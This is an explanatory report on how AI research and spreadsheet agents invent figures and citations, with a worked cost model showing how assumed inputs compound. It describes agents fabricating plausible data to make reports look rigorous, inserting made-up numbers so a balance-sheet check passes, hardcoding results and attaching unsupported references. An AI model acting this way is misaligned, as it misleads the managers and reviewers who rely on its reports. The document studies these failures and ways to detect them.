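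In three conditions, the model wrote out the flights itself, using Markdown (a text format for tables and headings), JSON (a format for structured data) or a setting that forces its answer to fit a given schema. In all three, 11 to 13 per cent of the cells differed from the flight data. The errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows, and the user saw no warning. If the same rate held for the library report, a 30-cell table would have three or four altered cells.

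That calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, and they may not be. The three formats had similar averages but behaved differently on the longest lists. Rows disappeared without notice, and the connection broke off partway. Only the schema setting completed these lists, and it took 1.5 times as long.

In the fourth condition, the program sent the tool's data directly to the user's screen alongside the model's commentary. Every field was correct, because the model never retyped the data, and the results arrived 3.8 times faster than with Markdown. A developer can prevent invented values at this step without a better model, at least for data the user can read in its original form.

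The study covers one travel service and tests only the rewriting step, so it does not measure how often a complete agent gives a traveller a wrong answer. Its average counts both abbreviated airline names and wrong departure times, although an abbreviated name does less harm. A changed time or price is as hard for the user to notice as an invented one, but the tool's output still contains the correct value, so a program could compare the two automatically.

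### Writing the report

Besides a table, the officer expects the report to include an account of the method, some comparisons and perhaps an estimate of future costs. If the agent's research has not produced this material, the model can still write the passages where it would normally appear.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from the phone maker OPPO's AI team, presents DEFT, a classification of the ways in which deep research agents fail. Five language models labelled failures in about 1,000 reports, and human experts helped refine the labels into 14 types. The most common type, at 18.95 per cent of all failures, is "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent makes a report look rigorous by producing "plausible but unfounded academic or empirical constructs", such as methods, data or case histories. The next most common,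 at 16.30 per cent, is failing to gather enough outside information.

The 18.95 per cent is fabrication's share of failures, not the share of reports that contain fabrications. It could come from many reports with one fabrication each or from a few reports with many. It would also rise if agents fabricated as much as before but had fewer other failures.

The study did not measure whether the agents meant to deceive, although the word "strategic" implies that they did. The people and models who assigned the labels worked from reports and records of the agents' runs, which show that a passage has no support but not why the model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues found that fabrication was associated with poor information gathering. That fits the simpler explanation that the model runs out of evidence and continues with the kind of text that usually comes next in a professional report. Kalai and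 colleagues' explanation of why models guess does not require an intent to deceive either.

In one of the paper's case studies, Perplexity Deep Research had to review 20 years of research on chemicals that stop steel from corroding, using statistics from scholarly databases. It could not access the databases, but it kept to its original plan of 11 chapters and filled them with material it generated itself. Zhang and colleagues classify this as rigid planning, though the result is close to what they call fabrication.

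In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had to estimate the size of the Chinese urban rail market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which a train draws current from the overhead wire. It assumed that each vehicle needs new strips about six times a year, or once every 100,000 kilometres. A metro train would then have to travel 600,000 kilometres a year, which means averaging about 68 kilometres an hour without ever stopping. The agent took the replacement rate from a 2017 industry report rather than inventing it, and Zhang and colleagues classify the case as poor handling of information. The rate enters the market estimate in the same way as an invented input, but a reader who follows the reference may see that it does not fit.

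FINDER also scores citation accuracy, the share of cited statements that the cited page supports. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored highest at 66 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research at 57 per cent. No other system scored above 42 per cent, and Perplexity Deep Research scored 5 per cent. These are systems from 2025, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that FINDER's demanding prompts lowered the scores. The measure also leaves out statements with no citation, so a report could state the figure of three minutes per loan without a citation and still score 100 per cent.

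### Passing work between agents

Many deep research systems divide the job among several agents. A searcher finds pages and condenses them, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. They studied Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, open-source systems that held the top three places on a public leaderboard in May 2026.

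Their method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received. A language model first looks there for passages that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. If they do, the model sets aside any passages without a citation and checks whether the rest are sufficient. Finally, it checks whether the sentence has the citations it needs. These checks identify four types of error, shown here with the library example.

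| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes give no time per loan, and the agent writes "three minutes" |
| Uncited input reliance | The notes say "three minutes" without a source, and the agent repeats it |
| Uncited output | The notes cite the staff handbook for "three minutes", and the agent drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | The agent combines figures from the handbook and the annual report but cites only the annual report |

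Hirsch and colleagues took 20 research tasks and sampled up to 200 sentences from each kind of agent. The table gives the share of sentences with any of the four errors. MS-Agent also has a reporter agent, which writes the chapters.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher (written summaries) | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
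| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which summarise one document at a time, make far fewer mistakes than AI-Q's searcher, which summarises everything a query returns. Combining sources therefore seems riskier than condensing one, although the systems also use different models. TrajectoryKit runs all its agents on a small open model, which may explain its orchestrator's very high error rate.

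An error in an agent's notes does harm only if it reaches the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced each error in the finished reports back to the agent that introduced it. In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent came from the orchestrator, although the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often, perhaps partly because the final report does not use everything in the researchers' notes. About 31 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. So roughly a quarter of all the errors in AI-Q's reports (0.847 × 0.31, or 26 per cent) were claims that the orchestrator added at the last stage without full support in the material it had received.

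These figures cover all kinds of claims, not only numbers, and they depend on labels chosen by another language model, GPT-5 mini. On a sample of 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same label as human annotators 76 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to show that the orchestrator is the main source of errors in AI-Q, but differences of a few points between agents mean little.

### Why later steps miss the error

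An invented number usually passes through several steps before it reaches the report, but it can rarely be checked along the way because an agent normally passes on a number without recording where it came from. The costing tool receives "minutes per loan: 3" and has no field for the source of the 3. In a spreadsheet cell, a guess looks the same as a measurement. The researcher's notes then give 120,000 loans, three minutes and 6,000 hours in one sentence, so the orchestrator has no reason to trust the second figure less than the first.

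Redoing the arithmetic does not expose the invented input, and comparing the report with the notes only confirms that the orchestrator copied them correctly. Hirsch and colleagues' test treats an agent's inputs as true, which is reasonable for finding out who introduced an error. If the researcher invents the three minutes and cites the staff handbook for them, an orchestrator that repeats both the figure and the citation passes the test. A real orchestrator also has little way to detect the invention unless it reopens the handbook.

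If every genuine figure has a citation, a missing citation can serve as a warning. Hirsch and colleagues tried this by telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information. They also replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the original pages. Together, the two changes added 5 percentage points to the share of claims supported by their citations, without making the reports worse in other respects. There is no such warning when an agent invents the citation along with the number, and someone then has to trace the number back through the record of the agent's work.

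## How an assumed rate carries through a cost model

How much harm an invented input does depends on the formula it goes into. The cost model in this example is hypothetical, as are all its numbers. A company's support desk handles 120,000 tickets (requests for help) a year, and a supplier offers software that would answer some of them automatically for $300,000 a year. A manager asks an agent whether the software would pay for itself. The agent finds the number of tickets in the company's records and the fee in the supplier's quotation. No document gives the other three inputs, so the agent makes them up. The last column shows the values the company would find if it measured them.

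| Input | Agent's figure | Origin | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets a year | 120,000 | Company records | 120,000 |
| Hours per ticket | 0.2 | Assumed | 0.15 |
| Hourly wage | $40 | Assumed | $36 |
| Share automated | 50% | Assumed | 40% |
| Annual fee | $300,000 | Quotation | $300,000 |

The agent combines them in one formula:

Net saving = tickets × hours per ticket × hourly wage × share automated − fee

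At 0.2 hours each, 120,000 tickets take 24,000 hours. At $40 an hour, that work costs $960,000. Automating half of it saves $480,000, and subtracting the fee leaves a net saving of $180,000 a year, so the agent recommends the software.

With the true values, the tickets take 18,000 hours and cost $648,000. Automating 40 per cent of the work saves $259,200, which is less than the fee, so the company loses $40,800 a year.

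None of the three assumptions is absurd. The true values are 25, 10 and 20 per cent lower than the agent's, but together they reduce the saving before the fee to 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.54 of the agent's figure. Correcting the assumptions in different combinations gives these results:

| Assumptions corrected | Net saving |
|---|---|
| None | $180,000 |
| Wage | $132,000 |
| Share automated | $84,000 |
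| Hours | $60,000 |
| Wage and share automated | $45,600 |
| Hours and wage | $24,000 |
| Hours and share automated | −$12,000 |
| All three | −$40,800 |

A reviewer who corrected one assumption at a time would see a saving every time and might wrongly conclude that the recommendation was safe.

### How the errors combine

Let *G* be the gross saving, the amount before the fee. It is a product, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum:

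ln *G* = ln(tickets) + ln(hours) + ln(wage) + ln(share)

A small change in a logarithm is roughly equal to the relative change in the number itself. The relative error in *G* is therefore roughly the sum of the relative errors in its inputs. Now suppose the errors are independent, so that an error in one input gives no clue to the errors in the others. The variances, which are the squares of the typical errors, then add up. If *r* stands for a typical relative error (the standard deviation divided by the estimate),

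*r*(*G*) ≈ √(*r*(hours)² + *r*(wage)² + *r*(share)²)

The ticket count is exact, so it adds no error. If each of the three assumed inputs has a typical error of 20 per cent, the typical error in the result is √(3 × 0.04) = √0.12, or about 35 per cent. (The exact formula for independent errors, √(1.04³ − 1), gives almost the same answer.) This is less than the 60 per cent that simple addition would give, because an overestimate of one input sometimes offsets an underestimate of another.

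Errors in the same direction compound when inputs are multiplied. If three inputs are each 20 per cent too high, the gross saving is 73 per cent too high (1.2³ = 1.728). If all three are 20 per cent too low, it is 49 per cent too low. If the errors are partly correlated, the combined error falls between the independent and fully correlated cases. It is about 0.2 × √(3 + 6ρ), where ρ is the correlation between each pair, which gives 49 per cent when ρ is 0.5.

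Subtracting the fee makes the relative error larger. The fee is exact, so the error in dollars stays the same, about 35 per cent of $480,000, or $166,000. But the net saving is only $180,000, so the relative error rises to 92 per cent. With *F* for the fee,

*r*(net) = *r*(*G*) × *G*/(*G* − *F*)

Here the multiplier is 480/180, or about 2.7. With a fee of $30,000 it would be less than 1.1, and with a fee of $450,000 it would be 16. Invented inputs therefore do the most damage when costs and benefits are nearly equal. If the combined error is normally distributed around the agent's figure, the software has about a 14 per cent chance of losing money.

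Agents also misread sourced figures, and the same multiplier applies to those errors. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on questions about 24 spreadsheets of fictitious investments. The answers were in the data or could be calculated from it. The best configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4 per cent correctly. The automatic scoring accepted numbers within 5 per cent of the right answer, which is a reasonable allowance for rounding. But in the ticket model, a 5 per cent error in the gross saving would be $24,000, or 13 per cent of the net saving.

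### Growth and discount rates

A forecast applies its growth rate once for every year it covers, so a small error in the rate compounds. Suppose the agent projects the number of tickets ten years ahead using an unsourced growth rate. At 5 per cent a year, 120,000 tickets become about 195,000. At 8 per cent they become about 259,000, which is higher by a factor of (1.08/1.05)¹⁰, or 1.33. Few reviewers would question an assumed rate that is off by 3 percentage points.

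The fee then widens the gap. If everything else in the agent's model stays the same, the annual net saving after ten years is $482,000 with the lower growth rate and $736,000, or 1.53 times as much, with the higher one.

Discount rates can have a similar effect. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a valuation reduces money that will arrive in the future. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, warn that an error of one percentage point can change the estimated value of a company by hundreds of millions of dollars. The standard formula for a payment that grows for ever shows why:

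Value today = next year's payment / (discount rate − growth rate)

If the $180,000 saving arrived next year and grew by 3 per cent a year for ever, it would be worth $3.6 million today at a discount rate of 8 per cent and $3.0 million at 9 per cent. Raising the discount rate by one point cuts the value by a sixth because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate widens from 5 points to 6. For a company with a saving a thousand times larger, the same change would reduce the value by $600 million.

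### Finding the assumption that decides the result

A break-even value is the value of an input at which the net saving is zero. For the share automated, setting the formula to zero and rearranging it gives

Break-even share = fee / (tickets × hours × wage) = 300,000 / 960,000 = 31.25%

The same method gives 0.125 hours (7.5 minutes) for the time per ticket and $25 for the wage. Each of these is 37.5 per cent below the agent's figure. The percentages match because cutting any one factor of a product by a given percentage cuts the product by the same percentage. Break-even values alone therefore can't show which assumption matters most. A reviewer also needs to know how far each input could plausibly be from the agent's figure.

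Suppose someone who knows the support desk suggests the ranges below. The last column shows each input's share of the total uncertainty, calculated as the square of its relative half-width divided by the sum of the three squares.

| Input | Agent's figure | Plausible range | Break-even | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per ticket | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 27% |
| Hourly wage | $40 | $36 to $44 | $25 | 4% |
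| Share automated | 50% | 30% to 70% | 31.25% | 69% |

The share automated is the only assumption whose range includes its break-even value, so it is the one to check first. Looking up the wage in the payroll would be easy, but it would reduce the combined uncertainty in the gross saving only from 48 to 47 per cent. Establishing the share automated through a trial of the software would reduce that uncertainty to 27 per cent.

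A break-even value is also correct only if the other inputs are right. The true share, 40 per cent, is above 31.25 per cent, but the company still loses money because the break-even share with the true hours and wage is 300,000/648,000, or 46.3 per cent. The reviewer can avoid this error by testing the assumptions together. The software pays for itself only if the gross saving is at least 300/480, or 62.5 per cent, of the agent's figure, and with the true values it is 54 per cent of that figure.

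### Static values in place of formulas

All these tests require a spreadsheet that recalculates. If the agent has typed 180,000 into the result cell instead of a formula, changing the time per ticket from 0.2 to 0.15 hours has no effect on the result. Accountants call a number typed in this way "hardcoded".

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on building complete financial workbooks, using tasks from two modelling competitions and a training course for finance professionals. ChatGPT Pro and the Excel versions of ChatGPT and Claude often entered values where there should have been formulas. The values were usually correct, so the agents had probably done the calculations elsewhere and pasted in the results. In one simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude filled the output columns with values instead of formulas. A manager who wanted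 to see the effect of lowering the growth rate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent would have to rebuild the calculation.

Yen and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each workbook out of 100 for accuracy, formulas and format. It agreed with experts on 92 per cent of 408 judgements. Some of the agents tested were built on recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best score was 92.4 on tasks that need no deep financial expertise and 72.6 on tasks that a recent graduate could do only with help from an experienced modeller. The scores do not measure whether agents invent inputs. In the paper's example task, the purchase of a fictitious company, the agent receives assumptions such as a 6.5 per cent interest rate.

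*FrontierFinance*, by Krumdick and colleagues, gave agents 25 tasks of five kinds, such as valuing a company or planning a debt-financed takeover. The agents had to find their own data and make some assumptions. Finance professionals graded ten of the tasks, comparing the two best agents with human experts.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
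| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Workbooks easier to rebuild than repair | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 scored higher than the human expert on three of the ten tasks, so results varied a good deal in ways the difference in average scores doesn't show. Both agents often replaced formulas with static values. One of them built about 88 hidden rows of white-on-white text to imitate a table that one built-in Excel function can produce.

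### Invented data and cascading errors

The graders of *FrontierFinance* also found fabricated values among valid results. One of the main checks on a financial model is that its balance sheet balances, meaning that what a company owns equals what it owes plus the owners' share. The agents often inserted an implausible made-up number that made this check pass, as the altered payslip deduction did in the previous section. Krumdick and colleagues do not report how many such values they found.

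A much smaller study shows more exactly how an agent handles missing inputs. In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements and the Wall Task*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) compared five spreadsheet assistants that run inside ChatGPT, chose the best, Excel AI, and gave it eight short problems. One was to calculate what a man spends if he buys apples every day for 30 days, "given the price per apple and the number of apples he buys daily", but neither number was supplied. Excel AI wrote correct formulas and left the input cells blank.

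The next version of the problem replaced "30 consecutive days" with "a month". Excel AI filled in a price and a quantity for every day, with prices from $0.32 to $1.18 and quantities from 1 to 13 apples. Grossman and colleagues thought the values reasonable, and nothing in the sheet marked them as invented. Excel AI entered the daily costs as static numbers, then added a formula that wrongly multiplied each day's cost by the number of apples again. The sheet gave a total of $1,351.85, while the daily costs add up to $160.09. Even with the formula corrected, the total would be based on invented purchases, so it couldn't show what the man spent.

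Further runs of the same prompt produced different spreadsheets, so one such failure in eight problems is not enough to estimate how often it happens. Excel AI ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, and ordinary ChatGPT with that model built correct spreadsheets for all eight problems. The two apple problems are still informative because a change of wording that should not have mattered led Excel AI to invent data instead of leaving cells blank.

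Leaving a cell blank is more honest than making up a number, but it can also mislead, because spreadsheet programs treat an empty cell as zero when they multiply or subtract. If the agent left the automated share blank, the ticket model would show a loss of $300,000. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) includes an example workbook that shows a company's forecast before and after someone fills in the missing tax, transport costs and vehicle depreciation. Forecast profit after tax for 2030 is $127.6 million with those cells empty and $88.4 million with them filled.

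*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* has 321 tasks based on real company reports, averaging 12 worksheets and nearly 600 cells to change per task. Experts removed parts of finished workbooks or inserted errors, and eight models had to restore the workbooks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 34.89 per cent of the tasks. On the financial modelling tasks, it filled about 90 per cent of the required cells correctly, but only 34 per cent of its workbooks were right in every cell. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a single wrong cell fails the whole task. Two of the benchmark's case studies show that wrong cells also affect other cells.

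In a model of a bank, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote formulas from textbook definitions without checking which rows of the workbook held the data. Only 3 of the 73 cells were correct. It also filled some cells that other formulas needed to be empty, and one of those formulas returned an error message instead of 0.0236. In a model of Procter & Gamble, it copied the debt calculation from a neighbouring formula and included short-term borrowing, which the workbook's definition excluded. As a result, the ratio of debt to equity came out at 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. A reader would notice the error message but could easily miss the doubled ratio.

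None of these studies isolates the effect of an assumed rate. *FrontierFinance* grades whole workbooks, *MBABench* supplies the assumptions in its example, and the apple problems have no true answer. Every task in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* has a single correct solution that follows from the workbook and the instructions, so an agent should never need to assume a rate. Arithmetic can show how large an error an invented rate can cause, but nobody has measured how often that error changes a decision. A direct test would remove one known rate from a finished cost model, let an agent complete it, and compare the agent's recommendation with the correct one.

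### Why estimate at all, and when errors cancel

People who build cost models have to estimate, because nobody can look up next year's wages or the share of tickets that untried software will handle. The graders of *FrontierFinance* criticised some human experts for assuming that costs stay at a fixed percentage of sales, or for using constant growth rates without a clear reason. Yen and colleagues describe managers who routinely replace an analyst's assumptions with their own before deciding on a purchase. An estimate is useful to these managers as long as they can see that it is an estimate.

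Defenders of rough estimates also point out that errors partly cancel. If the true time per ticket were 0.25 hours and the true share automated were 40 per cent, the agent would have assumed too little time and too large a share. Correcting both would multiply the result by 1.25 and 0.8, which is a factor of 1, so the agent's $180,000 would be correct.

Independent errors cancel much better in a sum than in a product. Suppose the company had 16 support teams of equal size, and the agent estimated each team's gross saving separately, with independent errors of 20 per cent. The error in the total would be 20/√16, or 5 per cent. In a product, the relative error grows with each uncertain factor, from 20 per cent with one to 28 with two and 35 with three. An error in a shared assumption does not cancel, even in a sum. If the agent used the same $40 wage for all 16 teams and it was 10 per cent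 too high, the total would also be 10 per cent too high.

Errors also don't cancel when they have a common cause. An agent that takes its estimates of the time per ticket and the share automated from suppliers' advertising will probably overestimate both. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found a bias of this kind in language models' estimates of US health statistics. The models' median estimate was 18.0 per cent, while the median true value was 40.3 per cent. A cost model that multiplied several such rates would have errors mostly in the same direction.

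A total can also be correct when the formula behind it is wrong. In one *MBABench* task, an agent added up the wrong four quarters of a company's results but got the expected number because the quarterly figures were close together. The formula would give a wrong answer as soon as the figures changed.

A labelled range shows the reader how much errors in the estimates could change the result. With the plausible ranges from the break-even table, the combined relative error is √(0.25² + 0.10² + 0.40²), or 48 per cent, which amounts to $231,000 of the gross saving. The agent could then report a net saving of $180,000, with a range from a loss of $51,000 to a saving of $411,000. This assumes that the three errors are independent and the ranges have the same confidence level. If all three inputs were at the bottom of their ranges, the loss would be $105,600.

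The estimate in the middle is the same as before, but the manager now knows that the software might lose money and that a trial would settle more than a look at the payroll. The true result, a loss of $40,800, falls within the range. (How to record the basis of each estimate is a matter for the rules on uncited figures in a later section.)

### Whether models' own ranges are wide enough

This argument for ranges holds only if they are wide enough. If an agent makes up the ranges as well as the figures, the ranges may be too narrow. A 95 per cent range should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, and researchers can check whether a model's ranges do so by asking it many questions with known answers.

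*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tests models' estimated ranges with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from a school science competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), so a model needs only the right order of magnitude. On the 500-question test set, three small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave ranges that should have contained the answer 99 per cent of the time but did so only about 65 per cent of the time.

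Asking GPT-4o-mini for more confidence hardly improved its ranges, which contained the answer 63 per cent of the time when it was asked for 90 per cent confidence, 59 per cent at 95 and 64 per cent at 99. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only some of the possible answers, with the extremes cut off. They prove that if this is right, asking the same question many times and taking the outer limits of the answers would recover the full spread of what the model considers possible. That spread may still be centred on the wrong value.

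GPT-4o-mini did better when the researchers replaced its stated ranges with ones built from the probabilities it gave to each possible answer. The new ranges contained the true answer 85 to 90 per cent of the time. As with the missing information in unsolvable problems, the model's internal calculations contained more information about its uncertainty than its written answer did.

Hobor and colleagues tested eleven newer and mostly larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 400 questions about health, personality traits and the labour market, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from raw data so that a model could not recall a published figure. The models' 95 per cent ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5 per cent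 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The best models' estimates were fairly good. Half of Claude Opus 4.5's were within about 23 per cent of the truth, so the 20 per cent errors in the ticket example seem realistic. When the models reasoned for longer, they gave wider ranges, but these did not contain the truth significantly more often. In a small additional experiment, web search more than doubled the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77 per cent, perhaps because the exact statistics were not online.

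Ranges that are too narrow can hide a possible loss in a cost model. Suppose the agent gave ranges half as wide as the plausible ones: 0.175 to 0.225 hours, $38 to $42, and 40 to 60 per cent. The reported net saving would lie between $64,000 and $296,000. The manager would see no chance of a loss and might skip the trial.

Both teams corrected the ranges with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In the version that Hobor and colleagues used, one first gives the model questions with known answers and divides the error of each estimate by the width of its stated range. The next step is to find the number *q* that is at least as large as about 95 per cent of these ratios. Each new range then becomes

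estimate ± *q* × stated width

If *q* were 2, a stated range of 45 to 55 per cent for the share automated would become 50 ± 20, or 30 to 70 per cent. The correction brought the ranges close to 95 per cent coverage in most of their tests, and Epstein and colleagues' version worked similarly well at 99 per cent.

The method works only if the new questions resemble the ones used for the correction. A company that had already automated many support desks could compare its past estimates with the results and calculate *q*. A company buying this software for the first time has no such record, so it would learn more by asking the people who answer the tickets or by running a trial.

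## What a citation requirement changes

The simplest remedy for invented inputs is to tell the model to cite a source for every figure. Suppose the manager in the ticket example had done this. The agent has no document that gives 0.2 hours per ticket, so it can search until it finds a real measurement, leave the figure out, keep the figure without a citation, or attach a reference that does not support it. The first three leave the manager no worse off than before. The fourth may do harm because it makes the 0.2 hours look like a measurement.

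A checker needs three tests to recognise the fourth case. Suppose the agent cites a trade association's survey of support desks for its figure of 0.2 hours per ticket. The existence test checks whether the survey exists, the support test checks whether it supports the agent's claim about the time per ticket, and the value test checks whether it contains the figure of 0.2 hours. A real survey that put the time at 0.15 hours would pass the first test and fail the third.

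The effect of a citation requirement depends heavily on whether the model has any documents to cite. A model working from memory has to produce the reference the same way it produces the number, while one that has retrieved documents can copy the reference from one of them.

### Citing from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for scholarly papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser told the models, which had no search tools, to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed. Software compared each reference with three scholarly databases and scored the match in title, authors and year out of 100. Naser counted any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated.

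By this measure, GPT-5-mini hallucinated 11.4 per cent of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated 56.8 per cent, with the other eight models in between. These rates seem to include results from some easier prompts, in which the model only had to choose five papers from a list. When the models had to recall papers unaided, the rate was 55.0 per cent for "seminal" papers and 74.1 per cent for recent ones.

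Most of the failed references were distorted versions of real ones. About 58 per cent scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had a model with web search look up 75 of these, it found that 71 were real. Counting the whole range as real lowers the overall failure rate from 42 to 17 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the failed references resembled no known publication.

Naser also ran a control of 3,030 prompts that did not ask for references and told the models not to cite specific papers or authors. None of the responses contained a formal citation, and Naser concluded that the request to cite causes the fabrication. The control showed that the models followed the instruction not to cite, but it did not measure how often they would cite, truly or falsely, without an instruction either way.

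Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compared five kinds of request. They gave four models 144 questions, such as what evidence supports a given claim, and asked for a paragraph with a fixed number of references. The table shows the share of references that their software could confirm as real.

| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
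|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Five, published within a given period | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight, in a survey of the field | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Five, without claiming access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Eight, with all three conditions | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the software could not classify between 36 and 61 per cent of the references as real or fabricated. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found that 4 existed and 16 were fabricated. They could not resolve the other 15.

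The models gave almost exactly as many references as the basic request called for, between 4.97 and 5.00 on average, no matter how few were real. At most 2.6 per cent of the references were dated outside the publication period, yet almost none of the papers with acceptable dates could be confirmed. A program that checked only the number, format and dates of the references would have passed most of this work.

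The largest of these studies is Xu, Qiu and colleagues' *GHOSTCITE* (2026), which tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science. Half of the 331,809 usable references were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

No single rate from these studies applies to other work. GPT-5 invented 51 per cent of its references in the test by Xu and colleagues, while the smaller GPT-5-mini had the best result in Naser's. DeepSeek-V3.1 did twice as well in Xu and colleagues' test as in Naser's. The studies covered different fields and used different prompts, and Xu and colleagues compared only titles. All three studies left out the strongest models of 2026.

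The studies do agree that recent publications are the hardest to cite from memory. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the share of invalid references rose from 28 per cent for those dated 2000 to 99 per cent for those dated 2025. This matters for cost models because they need current wages, prices and market sizes.

Asking for many references may make them less accurate. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that accuracy is highest for the first two references in a list, then falls sharply. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references, but even 10 is well beyond the first two. A rule such as "give at least eight sources" makes a model cite works beyond the few it cites most accurately.

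### From an invented number to an invented reference

These results suggest that merely requiring citations can lead a model to invent references instead of numbers. An agent that must name a source for its figure of 0.2 hours is in much the same position as a model that must list eight papers but knows only two. It also has the same incentive to guess if the grader counts the references without opening them.

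This is an inference, because none of the three studies asked a model to find a source for a particular figure, and all of them dealt with academic papers. A model might respond differently when asked for the source of a wage or a market size. The EY report, with its missing McKinsey source, shows that this can happen, but nobody outside EY knows what instructions produced its reference table.

A citation requirement makes figures easier to check. A reviewer can expose a false reference by looking it up, and a program can do most of that work. To check an uncited figure such as 0.2 hours, the reviewer has to search for any document that might contain it, and finding none proves little. If a cited source doesn't exist or doesn't contain the figure, the figure is unsupported.

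Xu and colleagues' software looks up each reference's title in scholarly databases, then on the open web, and flags the reference if the best match is less than 90 per cent similar. They ran it on 2.2 million references in 56,381 published papers on AI and computer security, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent a month checking the flagged references and confirmed 739 as invalid. Another 1,301 were genuine, and 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. About seven in ten flags were therefore false alarms, but people had to check only about one in 870 references themselves.

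The assistants also checked 400 references that the software had passed and found none invalid. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, or some 16,000 undetected invalid references.

Asking another model whether a reference is valid is a poor substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues gave each of the 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, with online search switched on. On average the models classified 38 per cent correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Baidu's ERNIE scored highest, at 56 per cent, by calling 94 of the 100 invalid.

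Naser found a filter that needs no database. References that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.6 per cent for those that appeared only once. When three or more models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6 per cent of the time. Invented references vary from run to run, like the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday.

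All these checks stop at existence. An agent can pass them by citing a real survey of support desks that gives no time per ticket. To catch this, the checker has to open the survey and look for the figure. (Programs that match numbers to sources automatically belong to a later section.)

An invented reference can also mislead a model that later reads it. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) gave three models false claims, with and without a randomly chosen citation. With the citation, GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate rose from 24.0 to 63.6 per cent, the largest increase of the three. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that a citation in the prompt, real or fabricated, raised hallucination rates on average in all seven models tested. Every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations.

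Both experiments changed what the models read, and neither told them to cite anything. But in a system of several agents, each agent reads what the previous one wrote, so a researcher agent that cites an invented survey for its 0.2-hour figure may do more damage than one that gives no source.

### Citing retrieved documents

A model that has been given the documents can copy a reference instead of recalling one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025), a small comparison of three tools, seems to show that a tool built around citations makes fewer errors. The test used 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Each tool answered the same five questions, from broad to very specific, with 10, 100 and 300 of the documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers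 from the user's documents and cites them, hallucinated in 2 of 15 responses, or 13 per cent. ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro each hallucinated in 40 per cent of theirs.

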